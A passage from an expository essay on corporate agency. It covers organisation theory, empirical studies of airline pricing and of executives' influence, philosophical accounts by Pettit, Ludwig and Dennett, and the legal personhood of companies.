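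Planners made of people also have what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call ulterior motives. A director who owns land next to the plant may favour closing it because she hopes to buy the site. A rule that she must leave the room during the vote protects the company's planner, much as checking the accounts protects its model.

But this picture overstates how much boards decide. At the June meeting, the directors had only one proposal to consider. The division head's staff had already rejected a sale and shorter hours, so they had made most of the decision before the board met. Replacing all nine directors with similar people might hardly change the company's plans, while replacing the division head and her staff could change them much more.

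### A coalition that takes its goals in turn

French's theory works best when a company has one set of aims that everyone can consult. *Seeing the elephant*, which approaches the debate about corporate moral agency from organisation theory, opens with a less hopeful quotation describing organised groups as "limited in ability to agree on goals, to communicate, and to cooperate".

Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm on limits like these in 1963. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. The members bargain with each other, and may cooperate in return for money, authority or a promise about policy. The bargaining produces a list of targets, such as levels of sales, profit and inventory, without anyone having checked that the firm can meet them all at once.

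A firm can have inconsistent goals for a long time because it rarely considers them all at once. Each department works on its own targets and accepts any solution that is good enough. The firm also attends to its goals in turn. Suppose the sales staff want the factory to accept special orders, while the production staff want long, steady runs of the same product. The factory may take special orders until the cost of changing over the machines becomes alarming, then favour steady runs until customers complain. By alternating, the firm avoids having to decide how much changeover cost it would accept to satisfy a customer.

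Cyert and March thought the search for new options was similarly piecemeal. People start looking when a result falls below its target, look first at small changes close to the problem, and stop when they find something acceptable. When the plant first lost money, somebody would probably have cut overtime long before anyone thought of comparing every possible use of the site.

Such a firm has a planner, but a fairly weak one. An analyst who watched the factory for three months would see it respond sensibly to whichever goal it was attending to at the time. Over three years, the analyst would see it reverse itself repeatedly and would struggle to find any fixed trade-off between the two goals. Spare money hides the conflict, because a rich firm can keep large stocks and satisfy both departments. A market shock is therefore a good test of whether a coalition has a common plan or has only had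 enough money to pursue several.

### The garbage can

In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen went further, describing what they called organised anarchies, with universities as their main example. People in these organisations have no clear shared preferences, don't understand very well how their methods produce results, and move in and out of decisions as their time allows. The three compared an occasion for making a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. A solution may even come before its problem, as when someone who is keen on a new computer system looks for a problem it could fix.

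They turned this idea into a computer simulation, which works roughly as follows.

1. Decisions that the organisation has to make come up one after another, and so do problems. Each problem takes a certain amount of effort to solve.
2. In every period, each problem and each participant attaches to one open decision, choosing from those they have access to. They pick the one that looks closest to being finished.
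3. Participants add their effort to the decision they have joined.
4. The organisation makes a decision as soon as the effort that has gone into it covers the demands of the problems attached to it at that moment.
5. Those problems are then solved, and the participants move on.

Suppose a university committee has to choose new library software, and the librarians' dispute about weekend shifts becomes attached to the choice. Settling the dispute would take 10 units of effort, and the committee puts in 3 units a week. If the dispute stays attached, the committee will settle it and choose the software in the fourth week. Cohen, March and Olsen called this *resolution*. If the dispute instead moves to a new working group on opening hours in the third week, the committee chooses the software that afternoon, but the dispute remains unsettled. This is *flight*. In *oversight*, the committee chooses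 the software before any problem becomes attached to the choice.

They ran 324 versions of the simulation, varying factors like the workload and who had access to which decisions. Resolution was usually not the most common outcome, and important decisions were especially likely to be made without solving any problem.

These results depend heavily on the rule that people and problems go wherever a decision seems closest to being made. The simulation shows that an organisation *could* make a steady stream of decisions with hardly any planning, but not how many organisations do. French's organisation chart is partly meant to prevent this, because it prescribes which problems go to which people. The order of events can help to show which account fits a real case. If the division head learned of the losses and then looked for a remedy, the closure was a plan. If she had wanted to close the plant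 for years and the losses gave her an opening, the closure looks more like a solution that existed before the problem it was used to solve.

### How an airline sets its fares

Outsiders rarely see a large company's planner at work. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) studied one in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, using bookings, fares, forecasts and pricing code that a large American airline gave them. The data covered about 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes.

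Three departments contribute to each fare. Network planning decides where to fly and how big the plane should be. Pricing lists the possible fares, and revenue management forecasts how many people would buy a ticket at each one. A program then sets how many seats to offer at each fare. The airline has used the same basic method for more than 25 years.

The method assumes that people who will pay only a low fare book first. It holds back some seats for the later customers who will pay more, using a formula known as Littlewood's rule. If the two fares are $p_H$ and $p_L$, and $Q_H$ is the number of people who will want a seat at the high fare, the program holds back $x$ seats, where

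$$p_H \cdot \Pr(Q_H > x) = p_L.$$

With fares of $200 and $100, the program holds back seats until the chance of selling another at $200 falls to a half. If demand at $200 is equally likely to be above or below 30, it holds back 30 seats and offers the rest at $100.

This is planning, because the program compares the expected results of two actions and picks the better one, but it is limited. The program ignores the possibility that someone who finds the morning flight too expensive will take the afternoon one or fly with a competitor. Bookings that push up the price of one flight don't affect the price of the airline's other flight that day. The program also works out each day's allocation as if it could never revise it.

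The departments make matters worse by failing to coordinate. In 11.7% of seat allocations, the program used fares that didn't match the ones on sale. A manager told the researchers that the pricing department chooses fares without using the airline's own estimates of demand. According to those estimates, raising the lowest fare on the menu would have increased revenue in 98% of cases, because the airline would have lost too few customers to offset the higher price. Analysts in revenue management also inflated their forecasts, initially overestimating demand for 93% of flights. The average error was about 25% three months before departure and shrank to about 7% by the end.

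The airline resembles Cyert and March's coalition in some ways, and Hortaçsu and colleagues compare the inflated forecasts to the manipulation of information that Cyert and March described. But the airline's mistakes partly cancel out. In the example above, an analyst who raises the forecast from 30 to 36 makes the program hold back six more seats, so it sells fewer at $100. A manager confirmed that the analysts inflate their forecasts to compensate for a known fault in the program. The inflated forecasts, together with chance variations in demand, reduced the share of flights priced too low, by the airline's own estimates, from 98% to 38%.

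To find out what these mistakes cost, the researchers estimated travellers' real demand on 140 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor. They then simulated what would happen if one department changed its behaviour and the others did not.

| Change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Pricing department removes the fares that look too low | −0.9% |
| Revenue management halves its forecasts | −0.9% |
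| Revenue management cuts its forecasts to a quarter | −1.3% |
| Revenue management doubles its forecasts | about +1% |

Neither department would have helped the airline by correcting its apparent mistake on its own. But the researchers tried only a few changes and didn't model how competitors would react. The two departments might have done much better if they had changed their methods together.

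The researchers also calculated the fares that a single, fully rational decision-maker would have charged, on routes small enough to make this feasible. These differed substantially from the real fares, so an economist who treats this airline as one player is likely to misjudge its fares. The result does less damage to the claim that the airline is an agent, because a planner can be made of several parts and can reason badly. The airline's system responds to forecasts, generally in ways that serve revenue. No individual at the airline sets the fares, and none could, since the departments supply 50 million inputs a day for the routes in the study. Other major airlines, hotels and car-hire firms divide the work in the same way, which suggests that this arrangement doesn't depend on one leader's habits.

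The arrangement is vulnerable to a different kind of turnover. The analysts inflate their forecasts to compensate for a flaw that somebody found in the program. A conscientious new analyst who doesn't know this could make the forecasts accurate and cost the airline money.

### Do policies follow the person at the top?

The airline makes routine decisions about fares every day, but a merger or a change in dividends is rarer, and a chief executive can attend to it personally. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested how far such policies follow individual managers. If a manager spends a whole career at one firm, the manager's influence cannot be separated from the firm's, so they looked for people who had held a top job in at least two large American firms, for at least three years in each. They found just over 500 such managers in about 600 firms, in data from 1969 to 1999.

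For each policy $y$, such as the number of acquisitions, they fitted an equation that we can write in simplified form as

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

$\alpha_t$ covers whatever affected all firms in year $t$, $\gamma_i$ is the lasting tendency of firm $i$, and $X_{it}$ covers the firm's changing circumstances, such as its size and profits. $\lambda_m$ covers the managers' own tendencies, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The following table shows how much of the variation in several policies the equation explained before and after Bertrand and Schoar added $\lambda_m$. The percentages are adjusted for the number of terms in the equation.

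| Policy | Without managers | With chief executives | With finance chiefs and other top managers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Borrowing | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |

The firm, the year and the firm's circumstances explain nearly all the variation in capital spending, so differences between managers explain little of it. Managers matter more for acquisitions. A manager at the 75th percentile makes about 0.9 more acquisitions a year than one at the 25th, in a sample where the average firm makes fewer than one. Most of the managers' contribution to acquisitions comes from people below the chief executive, especially division heads and chief operating officers. So even where a firm's policies depend on who manages it, the planner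 may be several people rather than one.

Bertrand and Schoar also examined how strongly a firm's investment responds to its stock-market value and to the cash it generates. These responses are closer to what the planner score measures, because they link information to action. Managers differed in them too, and those who responded more to market value tended to respond less to cash. A firm that changes managers may therefore start using the same information differently.

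Managers' tendencies also went with them from job to job. If a manager's first firm paid unusually high dividends for its circumstances, the second firm's dividends were typically 80% as unusual. The figure was 49% for acquisitions but only 5% for capital spending. As a check, Bertrand and Schoar looked at the second firm in the three years before the manager arrived and found almost no relationship.

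This timing makes it less likely that boards had already changed course and then hired managers to fit. But a board may decide to expand, hire a manager known for acquisitions, and wait for the new manager to start. The policy would then appear to follow the manager even though the board had chosen it. Bertrand and Schoar offer some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the managers' apparent influence. If boards were only matching managers to the firm's needs, that influence should grow when the equation leaves out the firm's changing circumstances, but it hardly changed. They acknowledge that firms don't hire executives at random and that their estimates don't measure what managers cause.

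Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers across firms and found that they help to explain how exposed a firm is to market-wide risks. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, suggest why managers might matter more in some firms than others. In a complex environment, managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they know best, and small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. In a simpler environment, their choice of what to focus on narrows the differences between them.

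### Luck and the chief executive

Some researchers think that much of the apparent influence of chief executives is luck. If a firm's profits vary at random for 20 years, under four chief executives who each serve for five, their average profits will differ by chance. To a researcher who doesn't allow for this, the identity of the chief executive will on average appear to explain 3/19, or about 16%, of the variation. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that studies of performance had mistaken a great deal of this luck for the influence of chief executives. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that, with a more suitable statistical method, the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce.

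Bertrand and Schoar's deduction for extra terms would remove the spurious 16% in this example. It works less well when good and bad years come in runs, because a run may coincide with one person's time in office. Their comparison across two firms handles this problem better, since a lucky run at one firm shouldn't continue at the manager's next firm.

Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce raised a more serious challenge in 2013. They studied firms whose chief executives had left for reasons that had little to do with the firm's plans, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement, and found no unusual changes in policy afterwards. Policies did change after other departures, as we would expect if boards often replace the chief executive because they want a new policy. This suggests that boards do more of the planning than the comparison of managers implies. Chief executives may still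 have influence, since a board happy with its strategy will probably look for a successor who agrees with it.

### Whose planner is it?

A leader's sudden departure is the most useful disturbance for deciding whether a planner belongs to the firm or to the person in charge. If it belongs to the firm, investment should respond to forecasts in much the same way under the successor, whose habits from previous jobs should have little effect. If it belongs to the leader, planning should falter while the post is empty, and the firm should then start responding to forecasts as the successor did in previous jobs. Its responses should change again when the successor leaves. Spending that stays the same whatever the forecast doesn't support either conclusion.

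On present evidence, the answer probably varies with the decision. The airline's fares come from a system that no leader could operate alone, while acquisitions and dividends seem to depend more on who holds the top jobs. The same company could therefore have a planner that is durable for pricing but fragile for mergers, which a single planner score would not show.

Policies that change with the leader are the hardest to interpret, because the change may have been the board's idea. Board minutes from before the appointment could show whose idea it was, and so could a later disagreement. For example, the directors might hire someone to make acquisitions and later tell her to stop, but she keeps buying companies. She was carrying out the firm's plan if the directors then dismiss her, and her own if she replaces them.

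## Whether the agency belongs to the institution, its members or the observer

Suppose the airline's fares would be much the same even if every analyst, manager and director left over the next ten years. The planner would then belong to the firm in the sense that it stays when people leave. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the firm plans anything, because people always did the planning and the firm may be only the arrangement under which they did it. Another sceptic might say that whether the firm plans depends on who is looking at it, and why.

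### A group that keeps its word

Pettit thinks the firm itself can be the agent, largely because other people can deal with it in speech. He lists five elements of group agency: the group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members acquiesce in this, they authorise a voice to speak for the group, they construct what that voice says, and the group is capable of commitment. Such a group is *conversable*, meaning outsiders can ask it what it intends, rely on the answer and complain if it does something else.

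An institution that commits itself to doing something gives up excuses that an observer predicting the same action would keep. Suppose a hospital orders 500 beds, and a journalist who has studied the manufacturer reports that it intends to deliver them by May. If the beds don't arrive, the journalist can say that the evidence about the manufacturer's intentions was misleading or that the manufacturer changed its mind. Now suppose the sales director, speaking for the manufacturer, says that it intends to deliver by May. Pettit calls this an *avowal*. The manufacturer can still say that it changed its mind, but it can hardly say that it misread the evidence about its own intentions. If the director *promises* delivery, the manufacturer gives up both excuses, though it can still say that an event such as a factory fire prevented delivery.

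Pettit holds that a group is an agent when its members live up to what its spokespersons avow and promise on its behalf. If a spokesperson promises to fill an order, for example, somebody has to buy the steel and put that order ahead of a more profitable one.

This excludes markets, which otherwise look like agents. When frost destroys much of the coffee crop, the price rises, people drink less coffee and growers elsewhere plant more, until supply and demand match again. The same thing happens after strikes and floods, and would still happen if all the current traders retired. But the traders haven't agreed to work together to balance supply and demand. Each of them wants a good price, and nobody can make a promise on the coffee market's behalf or answer for what it did last year.

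The persistence criterion doesn't require speech, so it can't exclude the market for lacking it. Prices carry information, and an imbalance between supply and demand prompts correction. But the market lacks a planner of its own. Each trader compares possible actions by how much they would earn, and no process compares those actions by how well they would balance supply and demand.

Pettit also does not count a line of traffic that blocks an ambulance as an agent. Together the drivers cause a blockage that none of them could cause alone, but they have no common purpose, and they would have done nothing to stop the ambulance if it had taken another road. Nobody could answer for the drivers as a group, although a paramedic could shout at any one of them.

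He goes further and claims that behaviour alone can never establish that a group is an agent. An observer who only watches a group can always suppose that its members are improvising, as the bathers on the beach were. A robot's owner can test it in a hundred arrangements of the kitchen, but a company seldom faces the same situation twice. A promise helps because the observer can learn from it what the company is supposed to do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and then check whether the members do it.

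"Never" is probably too strong. The airline's forecasts and pricing code would show in detail how its fares respond to a change in demand even if it had no press office. A smuggling ring may plan years ahead without ever speaking to an outsider. Pettit could reply that the ring still needs an internal voice, because somebody has to tell the members what the ring is going to do. That seems right, but it makes speech part of how human groups coordinate, not a requirement for agency, since the kitchen robot is an agent and can't make promises.

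### Hobbes and the charge of fiction

Pettit took the idea of an authorised spokesperson from Hobbes, whose own account was simpler. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a crowd becomes one person when all its members authorise the same representative. The group is one because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". Hobbes thought even a bridge could have a representative, such as an overseer with authority to arrange its repairs. A bridge has no aims, so having a representative doesn't show that a thing has a mind.

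On one view, a group is an agent because a representative speaks for it. If a monarch speaks for a nation, the nation's decisions are the monarch's decisions, by which everyone else has agreed to be bound. Townsend (2013) explains in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that List and Pettit dismiss this view as a "redundant realism", because we can restate everything it implies about the group in terms of individuals. Pettit also rejects the opposite extreme, which he calls *animation theory* and traces to the influence of Hegel, on which some transcendent force turns a set of people into a single centre of agency. He wants an account in which a group agent is more than a representative but involves nothing mysterious.

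His argument works best when the representative is an assembly. Hobbes said that the voice of the majority should then count as the voice of all. But because of the discursive dilemma, an assembly, unlike a monarch, may have to construct a voice that departs from the majority's view.

In 2014, Pettit distinguished three senses in which group agents might be fictions, and rejected all of them. Group agents would be *expressive* fictions if talk of them were metaphor. They would be *pragmatic* fictions if the agency really belonged to particular individuals and we credited it to the group for convenience, which is close to Hobbes's view. They would be *theoretical* fictions if a theory of society would lose nothing by leaving them out.

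The bed manufacturer differs from a character in a novel, since the hospital can find out whether the manufacturer kept its promise. But a fictionalist can reply that fictions also have real effects, as when chess players move a piece of wood because their "king" is in danger.

Lars Moen defends the fictionalist side in *Groups as fictional agents*. He argues that members who understand their group's procedure can misreport their views to get the result they want, as Worker 1 could by denying that the danger was serious. The members' own aims then explain the group's judgement. This argument is persuasive for three people voting on a safety measure, but less so for the airline, where thousands of decisions by different departments combine into fares that nobody aimed at.

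### Who creates a group agent?

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. If the group makes itself into an agent, it seems it must already have been one.

Townsend's example is a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* one evening. Two want the diving in place of one of the programmes, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. These majority views are as inconsistent as those in the workers' company, yet nobody would call the viewers irrational. They disagree, and the station has to deal with it. If the three pooled their money and bought the station, the inconsistency would become their problem, because they would have to decide what to broadcast.

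So the inconsistency matters only when a group has a purpose. Pettit must explain how the new owners can have one before they are a group agent, and he does so with the idea of a *joint intention*, which is made up entirely of individuals' attitudes. Each owner intends that they run the station together and intends to do his or her part. Each has these intentions because of a belief that the others have similar ones, and all of them are aware of this.

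Townsend accepts that a joint intention may explain why the owners feel pressure to be consistent, but not that it explains how they respond to that pressure. Adopting a procedure for reasoning as a group seems to be an action of the group, but the group supposedly can't act until it has adopted one.

The puzzle may be less serious than it seems. When people start a company, one of them usually drafts rules and the others sign them. Each signature is one person's act, and a group that can act may exist only once the last person has signed.

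Townsend tentatively concludes that whether a group is a person depends partly on whether others recognise it as one. Some philosophers think that people become trustworthy by being trusted, and something similar can happen to companies. When a steel supplier gives the new bed manufacturer 60 days to pay, the manufacturer gains a reason to keep proper accounts and appoint someone to answer letters. Recognition then helps to cause the company's agency, but it doesn't follow that the agency consists in recognition. If the supplier stopped believing that companies could be agents, the manufacturer's accounts would not immediately become less accurate.

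### Ludwig's shareholders and their proxies

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives the most developed deflationary account in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). He begins with the reasons for thinking that a corporation must be something other than its people. It can exist indefinitely, continue after every one of them has been replaced, and carry out a project that takes longer than a human life. It can therefore seem to have beliefs and goals that don't belong to anyone who works there.

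Ludwig thinks we can explain these features without a further agent. He starts with *status functions*, which things have because people collectively accept that they have them. A banknote can buy lunch only because people accept it as money. A *status role* is a status function that a person carries out partly by acting intentionally in that role. A treasurer, unlike a banknote, has a status role, because the job requires deciding what to pay. On this account, a corporation is made up of connected roles like the treasurer's.

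A *proxy agent* is someone whose acts count as the acts of another person or a group. If a lawyer signs a contract to buy a house for a client who is asleep in another country, the client has bought a house, because people accept that a signature under these conditions counts as the client's purchase. Similarly, when ten neighbours appoint one of themselves to speak for them at a planning meeting, her objection counts as an objection by all ten. The other nine contribute by accepting the arrangement that makes it count.

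Ludwig takes the members of a business corporation to be its shareholders, and the people who run the business to be their proxies. "The company closed the plant" then means, roughly, that the shareholders closed it through their proxies.

This lets him explain each of the puzzling features. The corporation can exist indefinitely because its roles don't depend on who fills them and last as long as people keep accepting and filling them. Its members are replaceable because someone who buys a share takes over the seller's position. A project can outlast everyone who works on it because different people do different parts. Cologne Cathedral, for example, took more than six centuries to build, with long interruptions, and nobody thinks a single builder lived through all of it.

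The account can also explain why a company's aims differ from those of its staff. A manager at the care-home company may work towards growth while privately thinking the company is already too big. She has accepted growth as her aim in that role, much as a barrister accepts the aim of winning a case.

Ludwig's approach is least convincing when it treats shareholders as the members of a corporation. Someone whose pension is in an investment fund may own a tiny part of the bed manufacturer without knowing that it exists, and it would be odd to tell her that she had promised beds to a hospital. The lawyer's client may not know what the lawyer did today, but she at least knows that she has a lawyer. A charity like the polio foundation has no shareholders. Ludwig's approach could treat its trustees as the members instead, so the problem is with choosing shareholders as the members rather than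 with the general idea of roles and proxies.

### Does complete turnover answer Ludwig?

Turnover alone isn't evidence against Ludwig's account, which already explains it. If everyone at the manufacturer left over ten years and it went on selling beds, a deflationist would say that successors had taken over the same roles. Higher scores for its model and planner wouldn't refute Ludwig either, since the successors' competence could explain them.

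However, turnover affects what counts as a good explanation. Frank Jackson and Pettit give the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule struck the weak point in the glass, but if it hadn't, another would have. The temperature of the water explains why the flask cracked, although it isn't an extra force acting alongside the molecules.

Similarly, if one clerk at the bed manufacturer hadn't ordered more steel when sales rose, another would have. The company's sales forecast and inventory target explain the order better than the clerk's biography does. A deflationist can agree but add that the forecast and target matter only because people in certain roles act on them. Both sides would therefore predict the same steel order.

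The remaining dispute is over what counts as an agent. If an agent must have intentions in the full sense that a person does, Ludwig's view is more plausible, since only the company's people seem to have them. On the thinner definition, which the kitchen robot meets, it doesn't matter that the company's planner consists of people with plans of their own. Ludwig's roles and proxies would then explain how a group agent works, just as a wiring diagram explains how the robot finds cans without showing that it has no goal.

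The deflationary account still prevents the mistake of counting the company as a cause in addition to its staff. If the manufacturer's staff pour solvent into a river, the company hasn't poured in any more.

Ludwig's account could look less natural if nobody at the care-home company regarded growth as part of their job, but their separate instructions combined to bring its growth back to three homes a year after every setback. The aim would then depend on how the roles fitted together, and no one in them would have accepted it. A deflationist could insist that the company had no aim and that the growth was a side effect, but this would be hard to maintain if the company also found new ways to grow when someone blocked the old ones.

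### Treating a company as if it had a mind

Pettit and Ludwig disagree about where an institution's agency is. Daniel Dennett's approach starts with how people predict behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, which is the *physical stance*, or from what its parts are designed to do, which is the *design stance*. It's usually much easier to take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the program knows the rules and wants to win, and then working out what it should do. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many different situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

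Deborah Tollefsen applied this to organisations in 2002. People expect an oil company to oppose a carbon tax because it wants profits and believes the tax would reduce them. They can make such predictions without knowing any employee's name, and they are often right. If such success is enough for people and chess programs, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for oil companies.

This appears to make agency depend on how much the observer knows. A rival might predict the bed manufacturer best by asking what it wants, while an insider does better by remembering that the head of production hates overtime. Dennett answered this sort of worry by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares in General Motors. If they didn't realise that many other movements would have placed the same order, they would have missed a real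 pattern. Similarly, an insider who can predict each memo from the head of production, but doesn't see that the company would have taken the order under almost any head of production, has missed something true of the company. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works depends on patterns like these.

We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, so being predictable in this way is a weak test of agency. A better test is whether attributing beliefs and desires lets us predict more than a simple rule would. If a shop reorders soap whenever the count falls below forty, we have no reason to mention beliefs. We have more reason to if the shop also stops ordering when it learns that the factory next door, whose workers buy most of the soap, is about to close.

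### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by the artificial intelligence researchers Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), argues that agency depends on the observer more deeply than this. It claims that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of four choices made by the observer. The paper starts from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that the observer has to make an independent choice before judging whether a system has each of these properties.

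The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on what the agent is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. The source of an action can depend on the observer. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, but whether an action is attributed to the system itself depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Two reasonable choices of variables can give different answers about whether an agent is present.

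Goals are harder still, because behaviour alone doesn't settle which goal a system has, as with the umbrella firm. An observer could even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a principle about which goals are meaningful. Similarly, whether a system adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. A company that always cuts production when orders fall is adapting if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows.

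Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that whether some systems count as agents can depend on the frame. Some frames may still be better than others. For example, nobody would seriously use a frame in which rocks try to convince people of things. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness might become a principle for doing so. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come.

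Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by criticising a measure proposed by MacDermott and co-authors. Under this measure, behaviour is more goal-directed the better we can predict it by assuming that the system does its best to achieve the goal. A mouse in a maze gets the lowest score for cheese-seeking if it moves at random, and the highest if it always takes the single best route to the cheese.

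Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching as well as possible. A second problem is how specifically to describe the mouse's goal, since it may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A third problem arises when there are two mice. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which means reasoning about what the other mouse expects of it. Exact calculations of this kind quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

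Each of these problems has an equivalent for companies. A firm that says it wants to lead the electric-van market gives no evidence of that aim if the market does not exist yet. The umbrella firm may want a larger share of all umbrella sales, or only of sales in the north this year. Two rival firms cutting their prices have to guess each other's intentions, so an analyst who studies one as if the other had no intentions of its own will misread both.

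Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right about what a score shows, and the same applies to the persistence criterion, whose score for an objective depends on which trade-offs the analyst decides to match. But how well a model fits depends partly on the system. If an analyst says that the umbrella firm is seeking market share, and the firm does nothing while its share falls by half, the description fits badly whoever the analyst is. The difficulty of the calculations is only weak evidence that there is nothing to calculate, as Rajcic and Søgaard recognise when they say that absence of measurement "isn't evidence of absence".

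### One ferry company and four boundaries

A hypothetical ferry company shows how much it matters where we draw an institution's boundary. Its head office schedules the boats, and a contractor forecasts passenger numbers. The investment fund that owns the company decides whether to buy new ships, and a regulator requires two sailings a day to every island, even in winter.

The disturbance is the fund's sale of the company to another fund, which wants its money back sooner. An analyst compares the two years before the sale with the two years after, and scores the model, objective and planner as before, using four different boundaries.

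| What the analyst includes | Model | Objective | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Head office and contractor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Head office, contractor and owner | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| All of these and the regulator | 0.9 | 0.62 | No single answer |

Head office makes no forecasts, so it scores zero for its model. Including the contractor, whose accuracy fell only from 80% to 72%, raises the score to 0.9. Head office settled 18 of 20 trade-offs about sailings the same way after the sale as before. Including the owner adds 20 trade-offs about investment. The new fund settled only 4 of those as the old one did, so 22 of the 40 came out the same way. Including the regulator adds 10 more, of which 9 came out the same way.

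A system that includes both the owner and the regulator has no agreed aim, so we also can't score its planner without first choosing whose aim to use. When the forecast shows that the winter boats will be almost empty, the owner's aim is a reason to cancel them, but the regulator's is a reason to run them.

If the analyst reports the lowest of the three scores, the result is 0 for head office alone, 0.8 with the contractor included, and 0.55 with the owner included too, although nothing about the ferries has changed. A graded criterion therefore still depends on the frame, and it can even hide that dependence, because 0.55 looks like a measurement of "the company". A yes-or-no test would have the same problem and give less information about its source.

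But each row describes a different system, so the rows don't contradict one another. Two analysts who agree on the boundary, the disturbance and the cases to compare should get nearly the same scores, even if their opinions of ferry companies differ.

The criterion also helps somewhat in choosing a boundary, because it counts recovery as well as survival. If the contractor goes bankrupt and head office restores the quality of the forecasts within three months by hiring another, then head office can maintain a model even though it doesn't produce one. That is a good reason to treat the contractor's forecasts as part of the company, and to regard the zero in the first row as misleading. The fund that owns the company is different, because it can replace everyone at head office but can't be replaced by them. Its aims therefore belong to a larger system that includes the ferry company.

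This procedure still depends on where the analyst starts and how long they will wait for a recovery. Someone who starts with the fund will draw the larger boundary from the outset. The analyst may not need to choose between the two boundaries, since the ferry company can be an agent inside a larger agent, just as its scheduler is an agent inside the company. An islander who wants to know whether tomorrow's first boat will sail can leave the fund out, but one who is thinking of buying a house on the island should include both the fund and the regulator, even though the resulting agent is less coherent.

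## What the law means by calling a corporation a person

An islander with a ticket for a boat that never sails can sue without deciding which of the four boundaries encloses the agent. The ticket names a registered company, and that company owes the refund no matter who makes its forecasts or sets its budget. Registration gives a lawyer a definite party even when an analyst of agency would still be arguing about the boundary, because registration doesn't depend on how the company works.

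### Many capacities from one certificate

Once a registrar in Cardiff approves a company's registration, the company can own a building, sign a lease, borrow money, sue its builder and be sued by its landlord. It remains the same company when its shares change hands.

Legal personhood is this set of capacities, and lawmakers can include more or fewer of them. An English company can sue for libel but can't vote or marry. In the United States, corporations, unlike human defendants, have had no privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Limited liability, which protects the owners' own money from the company's debts, is granted separately. Britain also registers unlimited companies, which are legal persons too.

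A corporation gets all its legal capacities at once and in full. By contrast, an organisation's model, objective and planner usually take years to develop, and it can lose one while keeping the others.

### The bootmaker and the pilot

In 1892 Aron Salomon, who had made boots in London for decades, turned his business into a limited company. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife, daughter and four sons took one share each and he took the other 20,001. He also left £10,000 of the purchase price in the company as a loan secured on its assets. The company soon failed. Its assets fetched too little to repay even the secured debt, which left nothing for the ordinary creditors, who were owed about £7,700.

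The lower courts held Salomon responsible for his company's debts because the company seemed to be Salomon under another name. In *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. The company had met the conditions for registration, so it was "a different person altogether" from its shareholders, and its debts weren't Salomon's even though he controlled it.

An even clearer case is *Lee v. Lee's Air Farming* (1960), from New Zealand. Geoffrey Lee owned all but one of the 3,000 shares in a company that spread fertiliser from the air. He was its governing director for life and appointed himself chief pilot. When he died in a crash in 1956, his widow claimed the compensation due to an employee's family. A New Zealand court thought Lee couldn't have been an employee, because he would have been taking orders from himself. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court,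 allowed the claim on the grounds that Lee, as director, could give orders on the company's behalf to himself as its pilot.

Lee's death also shows that legal personhood is different from agency. The crash killed the company's planner and probably destroyed most of its knowledge of farms and aircraft, but the company was still a legal person that his widow could claim against. By the persistence criterion, it had hardly any agency of its own, because Lee made all its decisions.

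### Three theories and Dewey's objection

Lawyers have long disagreed about what a corporate person is. On the *fiction theory*, which the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny developed in the nineteenth century, only human beings are persons, and lawmakers pretend for convenience that corporations are too. On the *aggregate theory*, a corporation is its members acting together, and its rights belong to them. On the *real-entity theory*, which Otto von Gierke defended in Germany and F. W. Maitland introduced to English readers, organised groups exist before the state recognises them. On this view, registering a corporation records a person that already exists, as registering a birth does.

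Ludwig's account of shareholders and proxies resembles the aggregate theory, while Pettit's account of group agents is closer to the real entity theory. Despite these parallels, if philosophers established whether companies are agents, judges would not necessarily know which rights to give them.

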